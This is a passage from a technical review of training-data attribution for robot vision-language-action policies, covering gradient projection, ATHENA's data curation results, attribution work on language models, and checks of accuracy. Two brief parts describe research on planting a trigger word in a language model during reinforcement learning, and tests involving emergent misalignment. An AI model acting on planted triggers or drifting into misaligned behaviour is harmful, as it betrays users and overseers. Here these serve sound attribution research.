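At four bytes per weight, the gradient for one recorded timestep takes up 13 GB, and the gradients for all 560,500 timesteps would take up 7.4 petabytes. The Hessian would have about $10^{19}$ entries and take up 44 exabytes. Every recorded timestep also needs a score against every rollout timestep. If engineers run the robot 25 times on each task and a rollout lasts about as long as a demonstration, there are 280,000 rollout timesteps and about 157 billion pairs to score.

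Handling the pairs is the easiest part, since summing the gradients within each demonstration and rollout first leaves only about 3 million products to compute. Random projection, which TRAK uses, reduces storage by shrinking each gradient to 4,096 numbers. All the training gradients then fit into 9 GB, and the matrix to invert has only 4,096 rows.

But the projection is a matrix with 3.3 billion rows and 4,096 columns, which would take up 54 TB. A program can generate it piece by piece instead of storing it, but still has to do 13.5 trillion multiplications for each recorded moment. It also needs the full 13 GB gradient first. On graphics processors with 140 GB of memory, *ATHENA* could run this version on only one moment at a time, taking about 51 seconds each.

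### Projecting the two factors of a gradient

The solution comes from work on language models. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, introduced LoGra, which exploits the structure of the gradient. Most of a network's weights are in layers that multiply an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For one input, the gradient is the product of two vectors,

$$\nabla_W\ell=\delta\,x^{\top},$$

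where $\delta$ is the error signal that training passes back to the layer's output. LoGra shrinks each vector with its own small matrix and then multiplies the results:

$$\bar g=\big(P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^{\top}x\big)^{\top}.$$

Suppose $x=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(3,-1)$, so the full gradient has rows $(3,6)$ and $(-1,-2)$. If $P_{\text{in}}=(1,1)$ and $P_{\text{out}}=(1,-1)$, then $x$ projects to 3 and $\delta$ projects to 4, and the product of these two numbers is 12. Applying the same projection to the full gradient subtracts the sum of the second row from the sum of the first, which gives $9-(-3)=12$. Projecting the two vectors first therefore gives the same result as projecting the full gradient, without building that gradient.

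For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, shrinking the input vector and the output-gradient vector to 64 numbers each takes two matrices with 131,072 entries in total and produces 64 × 64 = 4,096 values. A general projection to 4,096 values would need 4.3 billion entries. A VLA layer processes many tokens (pieces of image, text or action) for each recorded moment, so its gradient is a sum of products of these vectors, one product per token. LoGra projects each token's vectors before adding up the products. For a model with 8 billion weights, Choe and colleagues estimate that LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a general projection.

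However, LoGra can use only projections of this restricted form. In tests on small models, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC, a slower influence method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer.

### Inverting only the strongest directions

*ATHENA* also shortens the inversion. It stacks the projected gradients into a table $G$ with one row per recorded moment. A randomised algorithm finds the $r$ directions in which the rows of $G$ are strongest:

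$$G\approx U_r\Sigma_rV_r^{\top}.$$

Each projected gradient $\phi$ then shrinks again, to the $r$ numbers $\tilde\phi=V_r^{\top}\phi$, and the score for a rollout step and a training step becomes

$$\hat\psi=\tilde\phi_{\text{rollout}}^{\top}\,(\Sigma_r^2+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\tilde\phi_{\text{train}}.$$

The matrix in the middle is diagonal, so inverting it takes only $r$ divisions.

Choe and colleagues' analysis helps show what this discards. They find that damping weights each direction by about $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the direction's strength. With $\lambda=1$, directions of strength 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 have weights of 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so keeping only the first two would discard about a quarter of the total weight. With $\lambda=10$, the same cut would discard about 7%.

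Damping only weakens the directions that encode rare situations, such as the cup robot's bottom shelf, but truncation can remove them completely. Losing them is unlikely to matter much for choosing data to raise an average success rate, but it could hide the demonstrations that contributed to a rare failure. *ATHENA* doesn't report the value of $r$, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### The cost

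For π0 and the 50 tasks, the paper reports these computing times in GPU-hours:

| Step | Without the shortcuts | With the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and projecting gradients | 8,004.6 | 23.2 |
| Inverting the matrix | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8,054.6 | 25.7 |

This is a 313-fold speedup, nearly all of it from the projection. The low-rank inverse still matters, because without it the total would be 73.2 GPU-hours. On smaller sets of 5, 10 and 25 tasks, the speedup ranged from 236-fold to 406-fold.

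The 50 GPU-hours for the ordinary inversion are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. For 560,500 moments and 4,096 dimensions, the formula implies about 9.5 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU completes in seconds. The measured time may include loading the gradients, or the combined features from all layers may have more than 4,096 dimensions. The paper also doesn't give the number of rollouts used for scoring, and computing their gradients takes time.

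Even so, 25.7 GPU-hours is close to the roughly 30 that Agia and colleagues needed for one fine-tuning run of π0 on different hardware. Any team with enough compute to fine-tune a large VLA can therefore also score its fine-tuning data.

### Balancing 50 tasks

With one ranking for all tasks, the tasks with the largest gradients would take most of the places. *ATHENA* therefore computes two scores for each demonstration. One is its influence on rollouts of its own task, weighted by their outcomes, and the other is the same sum over rollouts of the other 49 tasks. Each score becomes a rank, and each rank a number between 0 and 1:

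$$u=1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\text{number of demonstrations ranked}},\qquad f=u_{\text{own}}\cdot u_{\text{other}}.$$

The method keeps the demonstrations with the highest $f$. A demonstration that ranks 5th of 50 in its own task and halfway down the ranking for other tasks scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. One that ranks 25th in its own task needs 0.9 on the other tasks to reach the same score. The lowest-ranked demonstration in a task scores almost zero, however much it helps on other tasks.

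The definition of the second rank is unclear. The formula divides it by 2,450, the number of demonstrations from other tasks, but the published procedure ranks demonstrations within each task's group of 50. Taken literally, this would put $u_{\text{other}}$ between 0.98 and 1 for every demonstration, and the rule would be almost the same as ranking each task separately.

The paper illustrates the need for balancing on six real-robot tasks with 120 demonstrations each, keeping two thirds of the total. A single ranking kept 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls, while the rule kept similar numbers for every task. The paper doesn't test how the unbalanced selection would have affected success, or compare the rule with removing the worst third of each task's demonstrations.

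### Results in simulation

The researchers fine-tuned π0 for 50,000 steps on each selection and tested it in two settings. The clean setting resembles the demonstrations, and the randomised one varies the scenes more. They then used the same selections, still scored with π0, to fine-tune its successor π0.5. The table gives average success rates over the 50 tasks:

| Demonstrations removed | π0, clean | π0, randomised | π0.5, clean | π0.5, randomised |
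|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% | 57.0% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 53.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 37.9% | 16.8% |

Averaged over both settings, π0 succeeded 30.33% of the time with half of the data and 29.43% with all of it. The paper also reports this 0.90-point gain as a cumulative 45 points, summed over 50 tasks. The per-task percentages suggest about 100 rollouts per task in each setting, so rollout noise alone gives the difference a standard error of about half a point, and differences between training runs would add to that. Removing 25% of the data gave a lower average (28.42%) than removing either 10% or 50%, which suggests that differences of a point or two are not reliable.

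The result does show that half of this data is enough to match the full dataset. But random removal also improved on the full dataset in this test, so some of the benefit may come from training for a fixed number of steps on fewer recordings, which lets the policy see each one more often. Performance also fell on some individual tasks, which the average doesn't show. With half the data, clean success at placing cans in a plastic box rose from 55% to 77%, but clean success at handing over a microphone fell from 49% to 29%.

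*ATHENA* concludes that curation helps more as the data grows, but its results only partly support this. Removing 10% of the data raised average success by 2.0 points with 5 tasks, 0.6 with 10, 6.6 with 25 and 1.8 with 50.

### Results on real robots

In the six real-robot tasks, a two-armed robot wiped a board, stamped a seal, fetched items from a shelf and did similar jobs. The researchers recorded 6.9 hours of demonstrations and ran each policy 25 times per task, or 150 times in total:

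| Training data | Successes in 150 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All data, one policy for all tasks | 90 | 60.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by influence | 102 | 68.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen at random | 75 | 50.0% |
| Two thirds, shortest demonstrations | 71 | 47.3% |
| All data, a separate policy for each task | 70 | 46.7% |

The 8-point gain over training on all the data is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The 18-point lead over a random selection of the same size is more than 3 standard errors, which is better evidence that the scores contain useful information, although the paper reports no repeated training runs for either policy.

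The researchers also studied two single-task policy failures. In the bowl-stacking data, some demonstrations began with the left arm and others with the right, and the policy sometimes sent the two arms to different bowls at once and stalled. Curation raised its success rate from 56% to 68%. The other task was to move a box under a shelf, dragging it if the way was clear and lifting it over any obstacle. Most of the demonstrations with distracting objects showed dragging, so the policy could learn to drag whenever it saw them, even with an obstacle in the way. Curation increased the share of demonstrations with both distractors and an obstacle, and the success rate rose from 52% to 74%. As in Agia and colleagues' bookshelf experiment, the imbalances were already known, and the researchers did not search for unknown ones.

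None of the competing methods in these experiments weights rollouts by their outcomes. The results therefore don't show whether scoring with the large policy selects better data than scoring with a small policy, as Agia and colleagues did.

### Transfer to another large policy

The gains look much larger for π0.5 than for π0. Removing half of the data raised π0.5's clean success rate by 6.3 points, but the same selection did not improve π0 in that setting. This is in large part because π0.5 did poorly with all the data.

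In the clean setting, four tasks account for 311 of the 314 percentage points gained over all tasks: hitting a block with a hammer (from 3% to 78%), ringing a bell (6% to 99%), pressing an alarm clock (22% to 91%) and opening a laptop (14% to 88%). The policy trained on the full data rang the bell in 85% of the randomised scenes, which are meant to be harder, so its 6% in the clean setting looks like a fluke of that run or its evaluation. The 8.6-point gain in the randomised setting is spread over more tasks.

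The paper does not compare against a policy fine-tuned on a random half of the data, so it is unclear whether the scores matter here or π0.5 just does better with less data. The transfer results support only the weaker claim that fine-tuning on data selected for π0 does not harm π0.5.

### Scoring with part of the network

Using gradients from only some of the layers also saves compute, and it made little difference to the quality of the selected data when Lee and colleagues tried it with GR00T N1. Results using the vision-language backbone, the action head (the part that generates actions) or both differed by about as much as repeated runs did (0.6 to 1.3 points). However, all the failed demonstrations were missed banana grasps, which are fairly easy to tell from successes, and the comparison did not include policies trained on each selection.

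Work on language models suggests that leaving out layers can reduce accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a small language model. Leaving out the attention layers, which held a quarter of the analyzed weights, lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and shortened the time per comparison by about a quarter. The paper describes this trade-off as acceptable.

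The choice of layers could matter more in a failure investigation. If a robot picks the wrong cup because it misread the instruction, the relevant demonstrations may show up mainly in the backbone's gradients. If it closes the gripper too early, they may show up mainly in the gradients of the action head. This is a guess, because the banana experiment contained only one kind of error. Engineers could test it by planting one fault of each kind.

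### The data that nobody has scored

All of these scores rank fine-tuning data. They leave out the roughly 10,000 hours of robot data used to pretrain π0, which is more than a thousand times the amount in the RoboTwin demonstrations, and the web data used to pretrain its backbone. *ATHENA* lists pretraining data as future work and warns that influence estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to it. As of November 2026, no published study appears to trace a VLA's behaviour to individual recordings in its pretraining data.

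Developers instead compare whole data sources. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) studies the effect of adding image captions, questions about object positions and plain text instructions to VLA pretraining. The plain text serves as a control because it has no images or actions, so any improvement it brings can't come from teaching the robot about scenes or movements. The paper proposes that such data helps preserve what the backbone had already learned. If so, a pretraining example can affect a robot's behaviour without resembling it, and an engineer who looked for similar recordings would miss it.

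*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a pretraining mixture of 74.2% robot manipulation, 7.5% navigation, 6.0% first-person human recordings, 3.7% simulation, and the rest mainly images with text. Testing each source's effect by leaving it out would take one pretraining run per source and would still not identify a faulty group of recordings within the robot data.

Outsiders often can't attempt this attribution because only the developer has the data needed to compute the gradients. According to Kadam and Parsa, most industrial VLAs train mainly on their developers' own data, and many papers report the amount of data in incompatible units or not at all.

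### What language-model researchers have done

Researchers have applied attribution to language models at pretraining scale, with datasets far larger than those in robotics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion weights and found that patterns of influence changed considerably with model size. The results show which training sequences helped make a response possible for the pretrained model, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response. Anyone investigating a robot failure faces the same difficulty, since the policy that fails is the fine-tuned one.

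That study compared its estimates with the effect of giving an example more weight while keeping the model close to its current state. This is a better comparison for large networks than full retraining, because their training never reaches an exact minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical preferences to training sentences, also interprets its scores this way rather than as predictions of the effect of retraining.

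For a long time, attribution searches covered only small parts of the training data. Choe and colleagues searched one billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which they say was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours to score this sample against 256 outputs, because the full gradients are too large to store and EK-FAC must recompute them for each batch of outputs. LoGra computes projected gradients once, stores them in 3.5 TB, and then compares them about 6,500 times as fast.

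In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compared every passage with 5,415 factual questions. It rescales each gradient with statistics from the optimiser, projects it to 65,536 dimensions, applies an approximate inverse Hessian and scales the result to length 1. The stored gradients take up 87 TB.

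When each question had only 300 candidate sentences, their version of TRAK ranked sentences stating the right fact near the top, scoring 0.401 on a scale where 1 means such a sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001. A method that works on 200 cup demonstrations could therefore fail on a million pretraining recordings. Much of their improvement came from scaling the gradients to length 1, without which long, irrelevant passages tended to rank highest. Long robot recordings could cause the same problem.

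The passages with the most influence were often not the ones that stated the fact. Chang and colleagues measured influence by taking one more training step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Passages from TrackStar raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average and passages from a keyword search by 0.83, although the keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) also found that top-ranked examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property under study, and that the results depend on the model's size, the method and the behaviour.

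Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers, the closest parallel to a robot failure. For 28.5% of them, the method found passages that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the test's answer was Australia, and both countries have one. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question, suggesting the model was guessing from general associations, in which case there may be no single faulty passage to delete.

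### What robots would need

Compute is probably not the main obstacle. At the rate reported in *ATHENA*, scoring 10,000 hours of robot data would take about 27,500 GPU-hours, and storing the projected gradients would require about 10 TB. But gradients depend on the weights, so a company that fine-tunes one base model for many customers would have to repeat the calculation for each customer's policy or settle for the base model's gradients. Formulas for multi-stage training, such as the one in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, are designed to connect a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data.

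Developers would also need to save checkpoints of the model during pretraining. Chang and colleagues suspect that a model learns very common facts early, so these facts leave only small gradients in the final model. If a VLA learns early in pretraining to close its gripper, its final weights may likewise contain little evidence of which recordings taught it to do so. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates influence from checkpoints saved during an existing run, without retraining from scratch.

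Much of the data for newer robot models contains no robot actions. *SWAM* (2026) trains a model to predict both future video and actions, using a pretraining pool of about 47,000 hours. Only 9,836 of those hours are robot recordings, and almost half the pool is ordinary or first-person video without action labels. The influence formula still applies, because video training changes weights that the policy also uses. But an engineer could not tell from a cooking video's high score what the robot learned from it, or whether deleting the video would make the robot safer.

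Testing the scores is harder still. *STRIDE* (2026) checked attributions for language models by training on 256 different subsets of the data, but its largest model had 1.38 billion weights. For larger models, the single-step test of Chang and colleagues is a substitute that takes less compute. A robot version could take one training step on a suspect recording and measure whether the faulty action becomes more probable. It would not show whether the robot fails more often, because one step changes the success rate too little to measure.

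Measuring success takes real rollouts, which better software doesn't shorten. Comparing the five training sets on real robots took 750 trials. At the average demonstration length of 34.5 seconds, that is about 7.2 hours of robot motion, slightly more than in the demonstrations, and someone also had to reset the scene each time. If leaving out one pretraining source raised the success rate from 50% to 51%, engineers would need about 39,000 trials of each policy, or roughly 375 hours of motion per policy, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A simulator could replace some of these trials, but only for failures it reproduces. Tracing one accident takes fewer runs, but confirming the answer would still require pretraining again without the suspect recordings.

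## How accurate the attributions are

An attribution score predicts how a policy would behave if it were trained on different demonstrations. The direct check is to train that policy and measure what changes. For robots, this takes so many training runs and rollouts that researchers mostly use easier checks, such as whether a dataset curated using the scores gives a better policy. A good result on an easier check may not show whether any individual demonstration's score is accurate.

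### What retraining can detect

Suppose that engineers use leave-out retraining and run the old and new policies $n$ times each. If both succeed in about a share $p$ of their runs, the measured difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50% success, a true difference of one percentage point equals two standard errors when each policy is run $n=20{,}000$ times. If each run takes ten seconds, like the cup demonstrations, that is about 56 hours of robot motion per policy, not counting the time to reset the scene. The measured difference would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time, so an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change takes about 39,000 runs per policy, as in the pretraining example of the previous section.

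The number of runs falls with the square of the effect:

| True change in success rate, near 50% | Runs of each policy for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 20,000 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 10 points | 200 |
| 20 points | 50 |

A single demonstration rarely has a large effect. If operator C's 40 cup demonstrations contributed equally to the eight-point gain from deleting them, each would account for 0.2 points, and detecting that would take about 320,000 runs of each policy. On a real robot, leave-out retraining can therefore test groups of demonstrations, but a single one only if its effect is unusually large.

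Differences between training runs add noise that extra rollouts do not remove. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the success rate between runs on the same data. With $k$ training runs per dataset and $n$ rollouts of each resulting policy, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{2}{k}\Big(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big).$$

Jeong and colleagues' Octo-Small runs had a spread of 6.4 points. With that spread, detecting a one-point change takes about 330 training runs per dataset, no matter how many rollouts follow, and detecting a five-point change takes about 13. The spread can be much larger on a real robot. Lee and colleagues trained on all their banana-grasping data three times and reported a spread of ±27.3 points in success rate, though some of that is rollout noise.

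Engineers can reduce the noise by starting both policies from the same positions, so that an unusually difficult position affects both equally. They can also avoid rollouts by testing action influence, which predicts how the probability of a recorded action changes. To do this, they can retrain without the suspect demonstrations and recompute that probability in the recorded state. For a diffusion policy, they would need a substitute such as the policy's loss on the action. This check has training noise but no rollout noise, so it is far more practical than measuring a small change in the success rate.

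### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed a way to test all the scores together. Researchers draw many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, usually half of it each time, and train models on each subset. For every subset, they add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of its members to get a prediction, and they measure the actual behaviour $M(S_j)$. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

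$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{M(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. Only the order affects the score, not the size of the predicted changes.

For example, suppose that a method gives four demonstrations the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0 and −0.2, and that the researchers train a policy on each pair:

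| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured success | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.4 | 2 | 45% | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 0.3 | 3 | 50% | 2 |
| {1, 4} | 0.2 | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| {2, 4} | 0.1 | 5 | 20% | 6 |
| {3, 4} | −0.2 | 6 | 30% | 5 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the score is $1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}=0.89$.

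Rollout noise limits how high this score can be. Suppose the true success rates of policies trained on random halves have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each policy is measured with 25 rollouts. Near 50% success, those measurements have a standard error of 10 points, so only a fifth of the variance in the measured rates comes from differences in the training data. Even perfect attributions would then reach a correlation of only about 0.45 with the measured rates. With 400 rollouts per policy, they would reach about 0.89. A low score on a robot may therefore reflect noisy measurements, so researchers need to estimate this ceiling before interpreting the score.

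Random halves are also a poor test of how accurate a method is for the groups an investigator would suspect. A random half of the 200 cup demonstrations contains about 20 of C's 40, and nearly always between 14 and 26, so the test would almost never include a policy trained without any of C's data. A method could score well on random halves and still be wrong about the effect of removing all 40.

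### Doubts from deep learning, and the replies

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the test example and on whether the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Robot policies are deep networks, so these results are a reason to doubt any attribution score that nobody has checked.

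In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found that most of the disagreement came from the new starting weights in retraining, the damping and the unfinished training. The straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse Hessian mattered less. The three main sources change which question the formula answers, so a mismatch with retraining does not have to mean that the calculation is bad. Bae and colleagues showed that influence estimates are often close to the solution of a different problem:

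$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(\theta,\hat\theta;z_i)+w\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

Here $D$ measures how far the model's outputs on the training data move from their current values, and the last term penalises changes in the model's weights. The solution shows the effect of giving the example $z$ slightly more or less weight while otherwise keeping the model as it is.

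This reply is useful to an engineer who wants to know what the current policy is sensitive to. It is less useful if the engineer plans to delete C's recordings and retrain from scratch, because the new policy may not stay close to the old one. The doubts about deep networks then still apply, and the scores are tentative until retraining confirms them.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the predicted effects of removing large groups of training examples correlated well with the actual effects, even when the predictions were far off in size. Their analysis also showed that this correlation does not always hold.

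A policy that always outputs one number shows how both findings can be true. With a squared-error loss, it outputs the average of the $n$ demonstrated actions. If engineers remove $g$ of them, the influence formula predicts a shift that is too small by a factor of $n/(n-g)$. The true shift is 1.25 times the prediction when they remove a fifth of the data and twice the prediction when they remove half. The factor is the same for all groups of the same size, so the formula still ranks those groups correctly. In a real policy, groups of equal size can have very different leverage, and the ranking can be wrong. C's demonstrations are the only ones that teach the robot to use the bottom shelf, so the error for them is likely to be larger than for 40 of A's.

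Evidence that attributions are accurate is weaker for large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper gives three reasons: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian at that scale, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the fact that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily change its behaviour. All three also apply to fine-tuned VLAs. The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) tests attribution methods for language models on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased data and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and the results were sensitive to the test setup. So robotics teams have no method they can assume is reliable for large models.

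Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* is the best evidence that accurate attribution is possible for deep networks. When training is repeatable, its predictions of the effect of dropping a few training examples almost exactly match the results of retraining without them. This suggests that much of the error in other methods comes from their approximations and from random differences between training runs.

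To explain a robot failure, *MAGIC* would need a separate calculation for each quantity of interest, such as the probability of one low lift. At the speed of DataMIL's metagradients, one query about Agia and colleagues' fine-tuned π0 might take 45 to 75 hours, if the hardware had enough memory. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a serious accident. However, engineers would have to record every random choice in the original training run, and they still could not use *MAGIC* to attribute the success rate itself.

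### When the size of the gradient is enough

A method can also find the right data for the wrong reason. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) tested this with a language model of 1.5 billion weights and a behaviour whose cause was known. A short warm-up with ten examples first linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the nonsense reply "QZXBT". The model then learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several answers to each prompt and training favoured those with higher rewards. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, half of the answers could earn a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should rank the answers that earned the bonus at the top.

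Retraining without the boosted answers supported the assumed cause. In a closely matched earlier set-up, this lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the reply by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random did not change that share on any seed. The earlier set-up differed only in that the bonus was available throughout training.

If N answers had received the bonus, the test counted how many of them were among the N top-ranked answers. Random guessing would give about 9%.

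| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The ranking by gradient size used no information about the behaviour, yet it reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. This is because the training algorithm scales each answer's reward by the spread of rewards in its group, and a group whose answers all earn the same reward produces no gradient. The planted bonus created differences in reward, so training steps that included it tended to have large gradients. The methods had mostly identified the steps in which the model learned anything. Among those steps, every method, including a random ranking,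 scored within about three percentage points of chance.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each newly generated answer and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted reply above one without it from the same group. Answers to which the model assigns high probability also tend to contain the reply, so the analysis corrected for this. Chance is 0.5. Similarity to the behaviour scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When the seed-1 model generated a new set of answers, the similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, too close to chance to count as a success. A researcher with only one of these runs could have reported either success or failure.

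An early version of the software stored only the first 65,536 weights of each gradient. These weights covered about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary table and missed the planted word, so the scores were meaningless. On all three seeds, the gradient of the planted word matched a query built from the model's real answers. It did not match a query built by placing the word at the start of an answer on any of them.

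Behaviour cloning does not scale rewards within groups, so this cause of large gradients does not apply to robots trained by imitation, but others do. A jerky demonstration that the policy fits badly can produce large loss gradients, and so can a long recording when the attribution method sums gradients over its steps. Either could rank high for many different failures. An engineer would probably believe that a jerky recording caused the failure, which makes a wrong attribution harder to notice.

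### The trouble with a single failed run

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that attribution from single test examples can favour training data that resembles the example in form over data that shares its meaning. Their method replaces the example with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, then scores training data by its estimated effect on that direction. The direction can come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a larger set of features that are often easier to interpret.

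Kowal and colleagues also show that simpler methods that use only probes approximate their scores and run more than ten times as fast. On tests that included emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways, the new methods performed about as well as classical influence functions, so their clear advantage was speed and scale.

The bias could be serious for robots, because camera images contain much that is unrelated to the fault. If the cup robot fails while a red towel lies on the table, a query built from that run may favour demonstrations recorded with the towel. Engineers could build the query from several failures of the same type recorded in different surroundings, or train a probe to recognise low lifts in the policy's activations and use the probe's direction as the query. The probe would also need checking, since it might have learned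 to recognise the middle shelf instead of the lift. Neither method helps when a failure happened only once and nobody can reproduce it.

### What the robot studies test

The robot studies mostly judge their scores by the performance of new policies or by whether the scores find demonstrations known to be faulty:

| Study | Main evidence | Comparison with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | success of policies trained on curated data | same number of random demonstrations |
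| Dass and colleagues | success of policies trained on selected data | random archive data in the real-robot tests |
| *ATHENA* | success of policies trained on curated data | same number of random demonstrations |
| Zhu and colleagues | success of policies trained on selected data | same number of random demonstrations |
| Li and colleagues | detection of planted faulty demonstrations | random scores for detection, but no random removal before retraining |
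| Lee and colleagues | detection of failed demonstrations, and success of new policies | none |

All of them retrain policies, but their main experiments do not compare the change the scores predict for a given subset with the change retraining produces. Agia and colleagues give a formula for the predicted change, but only up to an unknown constant, so it ranks possible deletions without estimating how much the success rate should change.

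Their RoboMimic experiments also provide much of the data needed for a direct test of attribution accuracy. They trained about 500 policies, each with a known training set and a success rate measured over 500 rollouts (standard error about 2 percentage points). Comparing summed attribution scores with success rates across the policies trained on random subsets of equal size would give something close to a linear datamodeling score. Dass and colleagues could do the same with their 10,000 small MetaWorld policies by fitting the scores on 9,000 and predicting the performance of the rest.

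Zhu and colleagues account for chance most carefully in the real-robot trials. They used two-sided Fisher tests, which compare two success counts, and corrected for making six comparisons. TUCO's policies were significantly better than policies trained on the full pool of simulated data on all three tasks, and than policies trained on a random selection on two. On the third, StackCube, TUCO's policy succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and the random-selection policy in 23, a difference that could be due to chance. The tests account for variation between trials of the trained policies, but not for variation from training the same policies again.

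Li and colleagues use planted faults, as Nautiyal does, but two details weaken the evidence. They report how many of 20 planted demonstrations their method catches when it removes 30% of the data. It caught all 20 in the drone system, but this was probably a favourable run, because the drone's average detection score (AUROC) at 20% corruption was only 0.67, with the same wide spread between seeds as at 10%. In the other five systems, the method caught 12 to 16 of the 20, so if it removed 30 demonstrations, 14 to 18 of them were good.

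The other detail is the approximation of the inverse Hessian, for which Li and colleagues sum five terms of a series with a damping of 0.01. If the largest curvature is 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 should be multiplied by 100, but five terms multiply it by only 4.9. Most of the correction for rarely seen situations is therefore missing, and the scores behave more like plain products of gradients. The paper argues that the ranking is more robust than the scores. That holds if the error is similar for all demonstrations, but the error is largest for those that affect low-curvature directions.

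### Why a better policy does not prove the blame

A policy can improve after engineers remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations even if most of those demonstrations were harmless. Suppose that 40 of 200 demonstrations are harmful and engineers remove the 50 with the lowest scores. A random choice of 50 would include about 10 harmful ones. If 20 of the 50 are harmful, the new policy will probably beat one trained after random removal, which would make the method useful for curation. But the other 30 were harmless, so an investigator who picked one of the 50 at random and blamed it for an accident would blame a harmless demonstration 60% of the time.

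The improvement can also come from a property shared by a whole group of demonstrations. In TuckBox, removing any large set of sliding demonstrations would have shifted the balance towards picking the bin up. The result supports the claim that sliding demonstrations as a group caused the failures, but it gives no evidence that the scores ranked them correctly against each other. An engineer would need that ranking to find the worst one.

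Data that Agia and colleagues curated with a small diffusion policy also improved π0, a different policy. A method can therefore choose good data for a policy without estimating how that policy responds to each demonstration, so better performance after curation is weak evidence that the method correctly explains the policy's failures.

Even if the demonstrations an attribution method selects beat a random set of the same size, a simple property such as recording length could explain the advantage.

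If deleting demonstrations doesn't improve the policy, the result is ambiguous too, because the remaining demonstrations may teach the same bad habit. Curation results therefore cannot show whether a particular attribution is correct. The relevant test for one failure is the one described earlier for a single accident, with a further comparison to a policy trained after removing random demonstrations.

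### Agreement between seeds

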